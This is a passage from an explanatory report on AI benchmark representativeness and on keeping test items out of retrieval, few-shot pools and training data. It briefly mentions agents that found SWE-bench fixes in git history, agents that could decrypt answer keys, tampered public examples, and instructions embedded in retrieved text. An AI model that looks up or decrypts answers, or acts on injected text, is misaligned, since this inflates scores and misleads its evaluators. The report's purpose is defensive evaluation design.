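Usage samples also have gaps, partly because people mostly ask for things they expect a system to do. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Many respondents said AI lacks judgment and management skills. A benchmark that copied current usage would include few such tasks and could fail to show when systems became good at them.

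*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) derives six common uses of AI, including summarising and reviewing work, from tasks that an earlier study had rated as suitable for ChatGPT. It then checks them against the most frequent tasks in Claude's usage data. This method is unlikely to find a need that no system serves yet.

Logs and surveys also disagree. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares company chat logs with a nationally representative survey of US workers about the tasks they used AI for. According to Voss (2026), in *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks*, the survey covered 13,920 workers, and its correlation with the logs was 0.34 for Anthropic, 0.11 for OpenAI and 0.10 for Microsoft. Directing an organisation's operations made up 4.1% of the uses that workers reported, but only 0.2%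 of Anthropic's logs and 0.0% of OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

Voss concludes that the logs miss management work, but conversations about it may well be logged under another label. If a manager asks for help with a memo about new procedures, a classifier given only the chat could reasonably label it editing. Bick and colleagues report that log-based measures tend to put chats into generic activities that many occupations share. Either way, a developer who took weights from OpenAI's log would give directing operations a weight of zero, so the lack of examples for it would never show up as a gap.

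Companies also decide which categories to publish. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Anka Reuel of Stanford says that no independent source can corroborate the companies' reports. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. This sample is far smaller than the companies', and Anthropic argues that public datasets lean towards casual use. Anthropic also concedes that analyses by labs often address the labs' own questions, and it has let three outside institutions run studies on Claude data.

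Even the published categories can be too broad to guide a search for examples. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, notes that OpenAI's "Seeking Information" category covers anything from interpreting symptoms to celebrity trivia. Good results on trivia would be weak evidence that a model can interpret symptoms well.

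How common a task appears also depends on whether a study counts conversations or tokens. In Anthropic's data on work conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many. An app would therefore count at least 15 times as much as an explanation in a study that counts tokens, such as *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens on the model-access platform OpenRouter. Some tasks are also more common on certain dates. On April 14, just before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common on Claude as on an average day in May.

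None of these counts measures importance. A user may ask for 50 recipes in a year and ask only once whether two medicines are safe together, but a wrong answer about the medicines could do far more harm. Weighting tasks by wages, as Wang and colleagues do in one of their comparisons, reflects economic value but gives little weight to low-paid care work. A developer can weight tasks by frequency, pay or possible harm, and should say which they used, because each gives a different average.

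### The case for narrow benchmarks

The strongest argument for testing with exam questions and coding exercises is that a program can grade them reliably. A staff rota, by contrast, may have several good versions, and two graders may disagree about which is best. Suppose a grader marks 20% of good answers wrong and 20% of bad answers right. A true 10-point difference between two systems then shrinks to 6 points on average, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many tasks. If the grader also prefers longer answers, the worse system may score higher. A representative test can therefore be less useful than a narrow one that is graded more reliably.

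Narrow tests are also better for checking performance on rare but serious tasks. If questions about drug interactions make up 0.2% of requests, a 1,000-task benchmark that matched usage exactly would contain two of them, while a separate test could contain 200.

Programming deserves some of the attention it gets. Wang and colleagues accept that software can speed up work in many other fields, and Ouyang and colleagues found that existing coding benchmarks fitted many of the coding requests in ShareGPT. But a score on coding exercises is misleading when presented as a measure of office work in general.

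Developers can cover more real tasks by combining several narrow benchmarks and reporting each score next to that task's share of real use. Miller and Tang tried something similar, but found suitable benchmarks for only four of their six common uses. Filling such gaps may not require a huge number of tasks. GDPval has 220 tasks, yet it covers the most skills of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues examined, and none of the others covers more job families.

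## Keeping test items out: records, filters and closed environments

Once a developer has decided which tasks to collect, the first step in keeping test items out is to list every benchmark that will be used for scoring, because a filter can't remove items from a benchmark nobody has named. A retrieval system can then apply safeguards before it searches, when it takes in an example, when it chooses examples for a prompt, and after it answers.

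### Before the search

The simplest safeguard is to restrict which sites the system may visit, using either a blocklist of forbidden sites or an allowlist of permitted ones. A blocklist misses every site its author didn't think of, so it would let through a copy of the pump question on a new quiz site. An allowlist would exclude that site by default, along with many useful pages. CAISI describes setting either kind of rule at the network level, where an agent can't simply ignore it as it can an instruction in its prompt.

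Neither list filters pages by their content. Valyu's medical agent searched only selected professional sources and still found answers to most of the PubMedQA questions in the test, because the benchmark came from those sources. A developer should therefore check whether the benchmark's makers took their questions from a site before approving it.

A date filter can remove copies made after the benchmark's release, but not older originals such as the college's exam paper. It can also miss newer copies if it checks only the date of a forum thread, because a thread from 2018 may contain a reply from 2024 that quotes a test question.

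The developer can also replace the live web with a fixed collection of saved documents. They can then screen the whole collection once, and every system they test searches the same text. If they find a leak later, they can remove it and rerun all the tests. But a fixed collection goes out of date, so it is a poor test of whether an agent can find recent facts. It also gives no protection if it contains a copy of the test questions that the screening missed.

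### A record for each example

When the system takes in an example, it should store a record of the example's history. Suppose it finds the reworded question about the drain. A useful record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint | a code computed from the text, which changes if anyone edits it |
| Found in | a file of reworded mathematics problems, row 48,112, downloaded on 3 March 2026 |
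| Earlier versions | a merged mathematics file, a benchmark from 2021, a college entrance paper from 2019 |
| Original author | the college's examiners |
| Edits | a language model changed the wording but kept the quantities |
| Split according to the host | train |
| Split according to the benchmark's makers | test |
| Licence according to the host | MIT |
| Licence according to the college | none stated |
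| Overlap screening | no shared run of ten words, but close in meaning to one test item |
| Answer | 75 minutes, recalculated |
| Decision | do not use for any system scored on this benchmark |

The two entries for the split disagree, which is enough to reject the example even though the search for shared words found nothing. The Soofi S consortium now makes the same comparison for whole datasets. The developer should keep the rejected example's record, or the system may find the question again on another site and accept it.

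Checking the split takes little effort, so it makes sense to do that first, then search for canary strings and shared runs of words, and leave the slower search by meaning until last. None of these checks can recover a history that nobody recorded. If a merged file doesn't list its sources, the developer can see only its "train" label, not the splits its examples originally came from.

Rejecting all examples with such incomplete records would discard a lot of good data, while accepting them all would let the drain question in if the search by meaning missed it. One compromise is for a developer to use examples of unknown origin when helping real users, where there is no score to inflate, but not for systems or thresholds that are about to be evaluated.

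### How complete existing records are

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. GitHub, Hugging Face and the research site Papers with Code listed no licence for 69% to 72% of them. Searching papers and repositories by hand reduced that share to about 31%, so more than half of the missing licences existed but hadn't been passed on with the data.

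The licence labels on these sites were also too permissive for 16% to 29% of the datasets, depending on the site. The auditors think contributors often mistook the licence for a project's code for the licence for its data. They built a tool that generates "provenance cards" listing a dataset's sources, creators, licences and dates. These fields would cover much of the sample record, but not the split.

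Newer audits check whether licence information survives when people reuse data. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that 62.3% had at least one link that declared no licence. One popular model for comparing sentences carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, and three require anyone who adapts them to keep the same terms.

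Among the chains with a declared licence at every link, permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, but every type of stricter licence survived in less than 7%. If legal conditions disappear this often, a note that says "test only" probably does too, since ignoring it carries even less risk. The audit didn't track splits, so this is an inference.

The top tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounts for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a declared licence was trained on a dataset without one. Correcting the records of a few widely used datasets could therefore help many developers. But the audit covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and the rest may be better or worse.

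A dataset can also carry a licence label without the licence text or a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.5% of datasets labelled with a common permissive licence lacked the full licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the GitHub applications in the same audit, 74.2% had both. The missing copyright notice matters more for tracing an example, because it may be the only statement of who made the data, whereas anyone can look up the text of the MIT licence.

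Licences are only part of a record. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) checked how many of the 30 fields in Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, could be filled from each of 602 papers that introduce datasets, and found an average of 19.2. Nearly all the papers gave a name, a description and a creator, but fewer than a quarter gave a collection date. A date filter for datasets would therefore often have to rely on the upload date, which is a poor guide to the age of the questions.

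These figures are approximate because a language model filled in the fields, and people checked its output for only 102 of the papers. The count also excludes information that appears only on a dataset's web page. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires authors who submit datasets to provide part of this metadata, which should make records more complete, though not necessarily more accurate. GPQA's split field, for example, was filled in as "train", which was wrong.

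### Tracing where a dataset came from

Even when each dataset's page lists only its immediate sources, a developer can trace earlier ones by following the links from page to page. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) automated this with agents that read a dataset's description, along with any papers, code repositories and blog posts about it, and list the datasets it was made from. The agents then repeat the process for each source dataset. Starting from 83 popular datasets, they built a family tree of 430 datasets with 971 links.

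The tree led to items from five benchmarks in 19 datasets. Two mathematics datasets drew directly on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems, and contained 79% and 58% of it. A third, Caco-1.3M, didn't list Omni-MATH as a source but was built partly from those two and contained 38%. For a model trained on Caco-1.3M and tested on Omni-MATH, c could therefore be about 0.38 even though the model's developers never chose to train on the benchmark.

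*OpenDataArena* (2025) traced similar links and warns that developers often treat such contaminated datasets as high-quality starting material for new ones.

Tracing and text searches miss different leaks. Tracing can identify a reworded or translated test item, because the link between the datasets remains even if no words match. But it depends on documentation, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't recover sources that a dataset's creators forgot to mention or hid. A text search needs no documentation but can miss a thorough rewording. In the pump case, tracing would work only if the person who merged the dozen datasets had listed them.

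### Separate pools for examples and tests

A developer who tests a system on part of their own collection has to keep the test questions out of the pool from which the system takes its few-shot examples. Monajatipoor, Mohaghegh and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence*, describe a careful way to do this. Their tasks include checking scientific claims and deciding whether an insurer should approve a treatment. Each few-shot example contains a short summary of the evidence, which they call silver evidence, instead of the long passages that a search returned. The procedure has five steps:

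1. The researchers separate the examples from the test questions, using the training split for one and the evaluation split for the other.
2. A language model summarises the retrieved passages for each example. It does not see the correct answer or the passages that experts marked as evidence.
3. The researchers save the summaries, so that nothing in a test question can influence them.
4. For each test question, a program picks the eight examples that share the most words with it.
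5. The model receives these examples with their answers, and then the test question with its retrieved passages but without its answer.

The first step has to come before the fourth because a program searching a mixed pool could retrieve the test question itself as the most similar example. The second step prevents the summariser from including hints about the answer in the examples. The researchers also removed the stated outcomes from insurance appeal records, since these would have revealed the answers. They saved the retrieved passages before the tests so that a reviewer can check what went into each summary.

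The paper doesn't describe a check for near-duplicates between the two pools. This could matter most for the treatment requests, which are synthetic and may closely resemble each other. The full method was 99.5% accurate on them. When the model saw only the eight neighbouring requests and their labels, it scored 66.5%, below the 74.0% it scored with no examples. If it had simply copied the neighbours' labels, that version should also have scored well, so copying is an unlikely explanation for the full method's accuracy. The comparison can't rule out near-duplicates, though.

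Random splitting makes this problem worse. Suppose every question in a collection has one reworded twin, and the developer randomly puts 80% of the items in the example pool and 20% in the test. About 80% of the test questions will have their twin in the example pool, and a similarity search will probably retrieve it. The developer should first group all versions of a question and then assign each group to one pool. Calibration data should be kept in a separate pool for the same reason.

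Items can also be related without being copies. In the CL-bench benchmark, several tasks usually depend on the same long document. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, used prompt examples from other CL-bench tasks to show a model how to list a document's requirements before answering. They never showed the model the grading criteria for the current task. In general, a developer who separates prompt examples from test items only by task may still put a test document in the prompt, because different tasks can share a document. Separating them by document avoids this.

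None of these measures removes what a model has already learned. SciFact, the set of scientific claims that Monajatipoor and colleagues used in their tests, has been public since 2020, so the models may have trained on it before anyone divided it into pools.

### Logs and reported exclusions

After a test, the developer should be able to say which examples the system used for each question. The log should therefore contain the search queries, a saved copy of each page, the examples in the prompt and the system prompt. A web address isn't enough, because the page may change.

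Public logs also let others check old results. Anyone can read the logs of submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard, so when people discovered that agents could find fixes in the git history, they could measure the effect on past submissions. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had been online. The benchmark's documentation hadn't clearly specified whether agents should have access.

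Publishing complete logs can create a new leak, since the logs contain the questions and often the answers. CAISI suggests that evaluators publish logs for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest private. If they can't publish any logs, they can still describe the settings and how they checked for cheating.

Evaluators also need to report what they did with leaked questions. Suppose a system answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The log shows that it found the answers to 50 of them, and it got 48 of those right. There are at least three ways to correct the score:

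| Treatment of the 50 questions | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| Remove them from the test | 652 of 950, or 68.6% |
| Mark them all wrong | 652 of 1,000, or 65.2% |
| Run them again without the leak, with 33 correct | 685 of 1,000, or 68.5% |

The third method is usually the fairest but takes the most resources. Removing the questions works well only if they are about as hard as the ones that remain. A reader can't compare two corrected scores without knowing which method each evaluator used and how many questions it affected.

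### Tampered examples

An attacker could also tamper with public examples, for instance by uploading solved problems with wrong answers. Liu's 2026 experiment with one-sided labels did not involve an attacker, but it suggests how much of a prompt one would have to control. The largest model partly recovered with a single "dog" example among eight. An attacker may therefore need to supply nearly all the examples, at least for that kind of task.

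A simple defence is to limit how many examples in a prompt can come from one uploader, though one person can open several accounts. The system can also recalculate answers where possible, as in the sample record, and reject prompts in which every example has the same label. A fingerprint shows whether an example has changed since the developer checked it, but it doesn't help if the example was already wrong. Retrieved text can contain instructions as well as examples, so the system should not be able to act on those instructions.

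### What benchmark makers can do

Benchmark makers can make copying less likely by gating access, so that people have to request the files and usually agree to conditions. This keeps out simple crawlers and gives the makers a list of users. But one user can undo this protection by uploading the files elsewhere, as happened with HLE and GPQA. CAISI suggests that makers consider similarly restricting written solutions, which evaluators need for checking transcripts but most users don't need.

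Benchmark makers can also encrypt the answers and include the key with the scoring program, so that search engines and crawlers collect only unreadable text. This prevents accidental copying better than deliberate lookup, because anyone who wants to score a system needs the key, and an agent that can run code may be able to find it and decrypt the file.

Some benchmark makers assume that questions will leak and regularly replace them. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps adding new problems, and *OpenDataArena* reports that a training dataset called DeepCoder-Preview includes an earlier version of the benchmark. Replacing questions is constant work for the makers, and scores from different rounds are hard to compare if the difficulty changes.

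### Invented content

Another way to prevent recall is to write about things that don't exist. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 long documents and 1,899 tasks based on them, all written or selected by experts. Some documents are fictional, such as the laws of an invented country, some alter real facts, and others cover obscure or very recent material. The model has to read the document and apply it. The one model tested without the documents solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, while the best of ten models tested with them solved 23.7%.

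This is strong evidence that models couldn't answer from memory when the benchmark appeared. But CL-bench is public, so later models may train on it. Evaluators can repeat the test without the documents for each new model, and a score well above 1% would suggest contamination.

Each document and its tasks took about 20 hours of expert work, and the full set took roughly 10,000 hours. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a less laborious way to make similar tasks for training, and benchmark makers could adapt it. A language model changes the names and numbers in a public document and reorders some of its parts. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without being shown the text. After the standard was rewritten, the model scored almost zero without the text.

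The method then tests whether each new question depends on the document by having a model answer it once with the document and once without. The question stays in the dataset only if the model meets at least 60% of the grading criteria with the document and at most 30% without it, and the difference is at least 40 percentage points. About a third of the questions failed this test at first.

Even when a benchmark's content is invented, training on similar tasks can raise a model's score. The same project's developers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 9,625 of these tasks, which covered 16 of CL-bench's 18 subject categories. The model's CL-bench score rose from 13.7% to 22.8%, and to 24.6% after reinforcement learning with a grading prompt copied from the benchmark. By then, the best score in their comparison was 27.6%.

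They don't report training on any CL-bench items, so this isn't contamination in the usual sense. The model had practised the same kind of task, and some of what it learned carried over to other tests. Its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose from 57.7% to 69.3%. The 11-point gain is probably real for tasks that resemble CL-bench, but it would be a mistake to read all of it as a general improvement in learning from documents.

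### Private tests and the saturation study

The most direct protection is to keep the test private. Nobody can find it with a search engine or download it by mistake, but outsiders can't check it for errors either. OpenAI found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them. Users also have to trust the test's owner, who may be selling one of the systems being tested, as Cursor is.

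Private questions can leak through use. To test a commercial model, a benchmark's owner normally sends the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer might store them. Repeated testing also gives away information, even if the questions stay secret. If developers can submit many versions of a system and publish the best score, that score may be high partly by chance, as it may be when they choose the best of ten prompts. Owners can reduce these risks by having the developer agree not to keep the questions and by limiting the number of attempts.

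Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), found that private benchmarks saturated about as much as public ones. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest level reached, that it can no longer tell them apart. For each of 60 benchmarks, the researchers calculated

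R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference,

and then a saturation index, exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with chance variation, and close to 0 if the gap is large. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks it was at least 0.7, which the researchers call high.

Only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that would have been weak evidence in favour of private tests, because that result would have a 6% chance of occurring if private benchmarks were as likely to be saturated as the whole group (about 50%).

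The index also depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers used the square root of the number of questions when they estimated chance variation. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions on which the top five models score between 86% and 90%, this method gives an index of 0.79 (high saturation), while using the full number of questions gives about 0.0005 (very low). When the researchers switched to the full number for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories, though the ranking remained similar.

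Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The link with the number of questions is partly built into the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error. The link with age is modest. 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend wasn't statistically significant.

Saturation is also different from contamination. A private test with no leaks will saturate if the best models learn to do the task. A leak will raise the index if all five top models have trained on the answers, because their scores will bunch together near 100%, but it may lower the index if only one has, because that model may pull ahead of the others. The study therefore gives benchmark makers a reason to plan replacements even for private tests, but it doesn't show that privacy fails to prevent leaks.

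Privacy also affects what a high score means. If five models all score 95% on a private test that hasn't leaked, they can probably do the task. On a public test, the same scores might partly come from memory.

Publishing a random 1,000 of 2,000 questions has some of the benefits of both. Outsiders can inspect the public half for errors, and membership tests get a fair comparison. A system that gets about 70% right should score about the same on both halves, with a standard error of 2 points for the difference, so a lead of 6 points on the public half would be strong evidence that something about those questions had helped. A small gap would be weaker evidence that nothing had, because of the kind of spillover seen with MuSR. When the maker replaces the private half, they can publish the old questions so that others can check the earlier results.
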